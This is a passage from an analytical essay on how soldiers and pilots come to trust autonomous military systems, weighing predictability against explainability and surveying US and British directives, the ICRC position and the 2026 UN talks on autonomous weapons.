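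An operator can reasonably rely on software that aims worse than a person if the control link often fails. In an invented example, the link survives to the end in 30 per cent of attacks, and a human pilot then hits 80 per cent of the time, so manual control succeeds in 24 per cent of attacks. Software that works with or without a link might succeed in 60 per cent, and a drone that stays under manual control until the link drops and then switches to the software would succeed in 66 per cent. A higher hit rate might therefore reflect resistance to jamming rather than good judgement.

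Manufacturers and military units also choose which hits to publicise. A video that ends at impact seldom shows the attacks that operators called off, the times when the software drifted to another vehicle or a patch of shadow, or whether the operator noticed the drift before the picture disappeared. A researcher would need this information to find out whether operators' reliance on the software is calibrated.

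### Pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026, the Air Force Safety Center reported that the programme had entered a new phase of developmental testing, which included integrating weapons. The aircraft therefore had no service record like that of Auto GCAS, and the evidence about pilots came from experiments.

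In research on swarms, an unreliable drone sometimes lowers people's trust in all the others, which psychologists call a pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that experienced fighter pilots in an experiment could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that pilots can judge drones individually. However, these pilots had no enemy competing for their attention.

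Managing the pilot's attention may be the harder problem. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns software that flies the pilot's own fighter while the pilot manages other parts of the battle. Pilots have to watch the software closely enough to stay safe, but if they watch it all the time, they gain little from handing over the flying. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because a pilot can ignore it until the chevrons appear, and then has only one manoeuvre to expect. An uncrewed wingman might turn away because it has found a threat, lost its link or run low on fuel, and the pilot alongside would have to work out the reason while flying a fighter.

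## Which should be favoured, and what do military rules require?

A pilot who has flown beside the same uncrewed aircraft for a year may be able to guess why it turned away. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that armies should invest mainly in this kind of familiarity. He says users of an autonomous weapon need to predict what it will do, while explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair it. The opposing view is that an army can't responsibly rely on a machine whose workings its own experts have never examined.

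### Handlers and their dogs

Wood, a philosopher, begins with weapons that militaries have used for decades. An anti-radiation missile looks for signals typical of radar stations, and a close-in naval gun identifies threats mainly by speed and heading. Neither needs AI, so there is no hidden reasoning to explain. The crew has to know when the weapon works and when it doesn't, and Wood thinks this knowledge can be enough for safe and lawful use.

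Wood compares more opaque machines to combat dogs. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with the dog can usually predict what it will do, including when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do but predict this dog less well. Wood sorts his own dog Buddy's sniffing into six kinds. When Buddy knows that food is nearby, he sniffs faster and more frantically. A stranger told this could do little with it without knowing how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

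Wood also argues against relying on explanations during a mission. If nobody is supervising the machine, nobody will read them. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the machine might encounter an object, so it would be either too long to use or too short to include everything that mattered.

A system's explanation may mislead the person supervising it. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program produced two maps of a photograph of a dog. One marked the parts that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other marked those that counted as evidence for a transverse flute. The maps were remarkably similar. A person who saw only the husky map might have concluded that the program understood the picture.

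Wood also worries about false confidence. An army might assume that soldiers who have trained on one robot can use another because both provide explanations, or that a robot with good explanations doesn't need a trained handler at all. Explainability would then become a formality. Wood supports this with argument and analogy rather than an experiment, but it fits the earlier finding that people with a more transparent display checked the machine's advice less often.

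His account of the USS Vincennes is less convincing. He fairly uses the case to show that poor teamwork between people and machines can cause a disaster without any opaque AI. But he also quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in their system, although they had acted against its correct tracking data. The large altitude display that the Navy's investigation recommended would have been a form of transparency, even though it would not have explained how the system worked.

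Buddy's sniffing is also a kind of signal. Wood can predict Buddy partly by watching him, and a handler who could not see the dog would do much worse. The comparison with dogs therefore supports both long training together and giving the robot a few signals that its handlers can learn to read.

### The case for opening the box

In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) of the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre focus more on what armies buy. They think companies' sales pitches make military AI look much more finished than it is. Companies may also keep their methods secret to protect their commercial advantage. The army then has to decide where a system is safe to use without knowing what assumptions its designers made.

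Lindelauf and Meerveld's technical example is software that learns by trial and error from its users' feedback. Such software often relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates what will happen in an untried case from the results of similar ones. The method usually assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in conditions produces a small change in the result. They point out that conditions in war can change abruptly.

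Soldiers who learn about a robot by watching it will expect it to manage a wet hall if it has behaved well in dry and slightly damp ones. But a thin layer of standing water could make the floor reflective, and the robot might suddenly fail to enter. An engineer with access to the software and its training data might have spotted this risk without taking the robot to a flooded house. This is probably the best reason not to rely on familiarity alone.

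Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that let a trusted government inspect a product while keeping it closed to the general market. They also want armies to build their own expertise and not rush systems into service just because they fear falling behind. Inspection has limits, since seeing a neural network's millions of parameters isn't enough to tell what it will do in a particular hallway. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that modern AI is increasingly difficult to understand and verify.

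The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wood agrees that engineers and troubleshooters benefit from explanations, and these are largely the people who would inspect a system under Lindelauf and Meerveld's contracts. The papers differ more over soldiers. Wood doubts that an army can reasonably expect its fighters to also be computer scientists, while Lindelauf and Meerveld want knowledge of AI at every level of the organisation. They ask what kind of explanation an end user or commander needs, but do not answer the question.

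### Outside the training village

Wood's view is hardest to defend when a robot meets something new. He defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", so an intelligent machine will sometimes have to act in situations its training didn't cover. He accepts that such machines can surprise people.

Holland Michel gave the example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the machine will do *given* what it finds.

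This works if the robot meets a new combination of familiar things. A section of soldiers that has seen it deal with stairs and smoke separately can reasonably guess how it will deal with smoky stairs. Guessing works much less well when the robot meets something nobody has seen it face. Wood then relies on the handler to recognise that the robot may behave unpredictably and to respond accordingly.

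A dog handler can often tell when to doubt the dog's judgement, because many of the things that upset a dog, such as an explosion or a crowd, are obvious to a person too. What confuses a robot may be invisible to the people beside it. Suppose someone repaints a hall with a coating that strongly reflects infrared light. The hall looks ordinary to the soldiers, but the robot's sensor readings may be unlike anything in its training data. Because of their long experience with the robot, the soldiers would trust its judgement when they should doubt it.

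Explanations don't easily fill this gap either. Lindelauf and Meerveld favour openness, but they say that object-detection software often becomes harder to explain when conditions differ from those in its training data. The commander could therefore receive the least reliable explanations at the doors where she most needs them.

A robot could instead give a simple warning that its surroundings look unfamiliar. Suppose, for illustration, that one door in 20 is unlike anything in training. The warning light comes on at 70 per cent of these doors and, by mistake, at 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, when the light is on, the chance that the door is unfamiliar is

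(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 42 per cent.

When the light is off, the chance falls from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. When lit, it signals that the robot's record is a poor guide to this door, but not whether there is a wire in the hall. The commander should then use a practised fallback, such as moving the section behind cover before deciding. But the warning may fail for the same reason as the robot's other judgements, because the software has to recognise unfamiliar situations that its designers may not have foreseen.

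### Trusting what a machine puts first

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on predictability or reliability, so it can apply to any tool, such as a rifle. The other is closer to trust between people. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams, describes this second kind as based on an understanding of a system's values, beliefs and dispositions.

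Roff and Danks argue that trust based on predictability may be enough for simple autonomous tools, but not for weapons that adapt in a changing battle. Soldiers can't memorise how such a weapon behaves, so they need to understand what drives it. Roff and Danks think this is difficult because armies don't buy, train with or deploy machines in ways that give soldiers a deep understanding of them. They recommend better training, more transparent design and continued evaluation.

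*Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes trust in AI as possible without reference to the machine's intentions or morality. But it rejects the idea that good performance and interpretability are enough, because trust also depends on training, leadership and how an army organises command.

Part of Roff and Danks's argument survives if "values" means only the priorities that someone has programmed into the machine. Suppose the robot turns back when

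chance of a tripwire × cost of losing the robot > cost of going round.

If the designers treat losing the robot as equivalent to 100 minutes of delay, and the rear entrance takes three minutes longer, the robot turns back whenever it estimates the chance of a wire at above 3 per cent. If they equate the loss with ten minutes, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. Soldiers who know the setting can anticipate how cautious the robot will be, even when it meets something new to both of them, such as a dangling curtain cord.

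Understanding a machine's priorities can therefore help people predict what it will do in new situations, but not detect errors in what it perceives. A robot with sensible priorities will still back away from a mirror if it mistakes the reflection for an obstacle. A neural network may not have priorities that anyone can write down this neatly, in which case soldiers would have to infer them from its behaviour, as Wood does with Buddy.

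### Explain early, signal briefly, account afterwards

Much of the conflict between predictability and transparency comes from assuming that a robot must provide explanations while it is acting. A proposal called displaced transparency would give people most of the information when they are less busy. During training and planning, soldiers would learn why the robot acts as it does and what its limits are. They would receive only brief signals during the action and could examine the robot's decisions in detail afterwards.

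For the building-entry robot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Time available | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, months before | Weeks | Testers see the planner's rules, its priorities, and its error rates in dust, in smoke and near mirrors |
| Training | Minutes per door | After each retreat, soldiers see the sensor picture and the robot's reason; an instructor tells them whether the wire was real |
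| Briefing, an hour before | Ten minutes | The commander explains the planned route, the battery limit, the software version and any conditions that testers never tried |
| At the door | Four seconds | A red light means a threat, an amber one a fault; a spot of light marks the suspected wire |
| Afterwards | Hours | Investigators see the sensor recordings, the options that the planner considered and the soldiers' commands |

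A shared plan can provide all three levels of the SAT model without any message. Suppose the commander has briefed her section that the robot will check three rooms in order, spend a minute in each and come back through the same door. If it has been inside for 90 seconds and she has heard nothing, she knows that it should be in the second room, that it is there to look for people or traps, and that it will go to the third room next.

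She could also be wrong, because a robot lying upside down in the first room would also be silent. The plan therefore needs a time limit, perhaps four minutes, after which silence counts as a failure. If everyone knows the plan, the robot's messages can also be much shorter, because it has to report only departures from the plan. Soldiers will understand more from "skipping room two" if they know why the robot was going there.

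This partly answers Wood's objection that an advance explanation must be either too long or incomplete. Training doesn't have to list every combination of light, angle and temperature. Soldiers can learn from examples that the robot handles reflections badly and expect problems with a polished floor, though they may generalise wrongly. With the F-16's collision-avoidance system, pilots similarly learned one manoeuvre beforehand and saw only two moving arrows in flight.

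Debriefing after a mission can improve the next one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined studies of debriefs, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. The participants reviewed their own work, so the studies don't show that reviewing a robot's log would help as much. The log should include the original sensor recordings, because the robot's stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

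People also tend to ask for an explanation only when something surprises them. This saves time when they understand the robot well. But soldiers who wrongly think they understand it won't ask, and a debrief may reinforce their mistake if the whole section shares it. After ten missions in which the robot's unnecessary retreats did no harm, they might treat all its retreats as harmless.

### When the explanation goes out of date

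The main weakness of explaining things in advance is that what was explained can change before the mission. For example, a robot's old software might retreat from all 100 halls that have mirrors, two of which also contain tripwires. Soldiers would then learn to look inside, see the mirror and carry on, which is safe in 98 of the halls but would lead them into a tripwire in the other two.

An update then greatly improves the robot. It now retreats from both halls with wires and from only two of the others, so half its retreats near mirrors are justified. The soldiers' training was accurate when they received it, but those who keep their old habit will still walk into the same two wires, even though the robot could now have warned them.

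An update can also make an old habit more dangerous. Suppose the engineers discover that cables lying flat on the floor are nearly always harmless, and stop the robot from turning back for them. A section that has learned to treat the robot's entry as a sign of a clear floor might then follow it in over a cable. The robot behaves as its engineers intended, but the soldiers have lost a warning they had relied on without telling anyone.

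Retraining after every update would take a lot of time. If updates arrived every two weeks and a section practised at 100 doors each time, at two minutes a door, it would practise for about 87 hours a year, more than two working weeks. Designers could reduce this by changing the robot's behaviour less often and by keeping its few named actions and signals the same. They could also prevent the robot from starting in automatic mode until the commander confirms that her section has trained on the current version.

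US rules already deal with part of this problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. These records would help an investigator find out which software was running at the door, but a rifleman wouldn't learn from them that the robot now ignores cables.

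A US defence department policy on systems that stop drones also depends on deciding which changes matter. According to the announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but engineers may consider a change minor because the system performs better overall, even when its users would consider it major because it no longer does what they expect.

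The enemy can also make an explanation obsolete while the software stays the same. Suppose soldiers learn that the robot detects 95 per cent of tripwires, and the enemy then switches to traps with an infrared beam. The version number is unchanged and the figure is still true of wires, but soldiers can no longer use that figure to judge how safe the hall is. Only recent reports from other units could correct the briefing, and the first units to meet the new trap would have none.

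### What national rules require

Wood's proposal about dogs and Lindelauf and Meerveld's proposal about contracts are not binding. Binding rules come from national directives and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Most of these rules concern weapons, so several of the most important ones do not cover an unarmed robot that turns round in a doorway.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the central requirement of the 2023 version, that the design of such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves open whether a person must approve each shot. By arming an active protection system, a vehicle commander may already have exercised judgement over all its later launches.

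The 2023 directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, get feedback on the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Wood notes that the directive also treats explainability as relevant. The directive exempts some systems from an extra senior-level review. They include supervised defences that engage materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, to protect crewed vehicles or bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms.

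The 2023 version may already have been replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so a designer should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. An accompanying summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. Steering and control are closer to directability, people's ability to influence what a machine does, than to predictability or explanation.

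US doctrine on choosing targets has moved towards less direct human involvement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. Under the change, humans would decide whether to veto an action rather than whether to approve it, which is useful only if they have enough time to veto. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

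Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI in defence generally, so it could apply to an unarmed robot with an AI planner. According to the British discussion card, it requires suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand a system's behaviour and limitations. It emphasises "transparency, explainability, and interpretability" in design, and requires assessment throughout a system's life.

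The card presents these qualities as ways for operators to understand and predict what a system will do. On this reading, explanation is partly a means to predictability, so a robot that explained itself well but kept surprising its section would fail at one purpose of explanation. Within JSP 936, the requirement to keep assessing a system best addresses explanations that go out of date, provided the assessors check whether soldiers' expectations are still correct as well as examining the machine.

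### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position describes these as weapons designed or used so that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. People must be able to do all three, so a weapon that is predictable but opaque might fail the test. This is not certain, because the position concerns the weapon's effects, and a crew may be able to explain why an interceptor hit a missile without being able to explain how the software classified the missile.

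The ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with rules that protect civilians because their effects are difficult to predict and limit (reported in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The person who switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An army that can't foresee the effects can't properly judge beforehand whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

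*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unpredictability should limit how, when and where armies use a weapon, but that it doesn't justify conclusions about autonomous weapons as a class. An active protection system that sometimes fires at birds might be acceptable in an empty desert and indefensible in a market. This view is closer to the ICRC's than it sounds, since the ICRC's definition also covers how people use a weapon. The remaining difference matters most for a weapon that is unpredictable everywhere.

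States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A UN group of governmental experts prepared a final report for the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report set out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations. The experts agreed on the elements but left their legal status undecided. In a 2023 report, the group said that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and should train and instruct its operators.

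The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

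Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The wording reflected a disagreement over binding rules, which most countries wanted and the United States and Russia opposed. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. For now, an army that fields an autonomous weapon has the same international obligations as before the conference.

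### Duties before and during use

Those obligations already apply to autonomous weapons. Wood cites Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined it to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies. Its announcement on counter-drone systems asks for these reviews to be done generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough for a system whose behaviour is well known from testing, but it leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar one.

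The table separates duties an army must meet before using a system from those that continue during use. The ICRC's position is a recommendation, while the others bind the states or departments they apply to.

| Source | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Review the legality of new weapons | Distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm, take feasible precautions |
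| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Test realistically; design for human judgement and a clear interface | Exercise appropriate judgement over force |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Prepare qualified staff; design for transparency and explainability | Monitor performance and manage risks |
| ICRC position | Do not develop unpredictable weapons or weapons that target people | Restrict how armies use the rest |

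For a very fast weapon, people have to meet most of the duties in the right-hand column in advance. The crew of a vehicle with active protection has to look for bystanders when it arms the system, and again whenever the street becomes more crowded. For a slower weapon, a ten-second veto window may be long enough to check the target again. The time budget therefore partly determines which precautions count as feasible, and an army that shortens it by choosing a faster weapon needs to do more of the checking beforehand.

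None of these rules appears to rank either predictability or transparency above the other. The ICRC asks for both. JSP 936 emphasises transparency, partly so that operators can predict what a system will do. The US directive calls for human judgement and an understandable interface, and leaves the balance to designers. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, finds that states' discussions have focused on whether people can sufficiently constrain a system's behaviour, and have almost never raised the idea of relying on trust. This emphasis slightly favours predictability, since a machine can produce a fluent explanation of its actions and still do something nobody wanted.

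The rules also don't seem to require a full explanation during the action. An army could explain the entry robot to its testers and soldiers beforehand, give the commander two coloured lights at the door, and keep a detailed log for investigators. If the army put a gun on the robot, the commander would still have only four seconds, but the army would also need a legal review and, in the United States, a design that satisfied the weapons directive.
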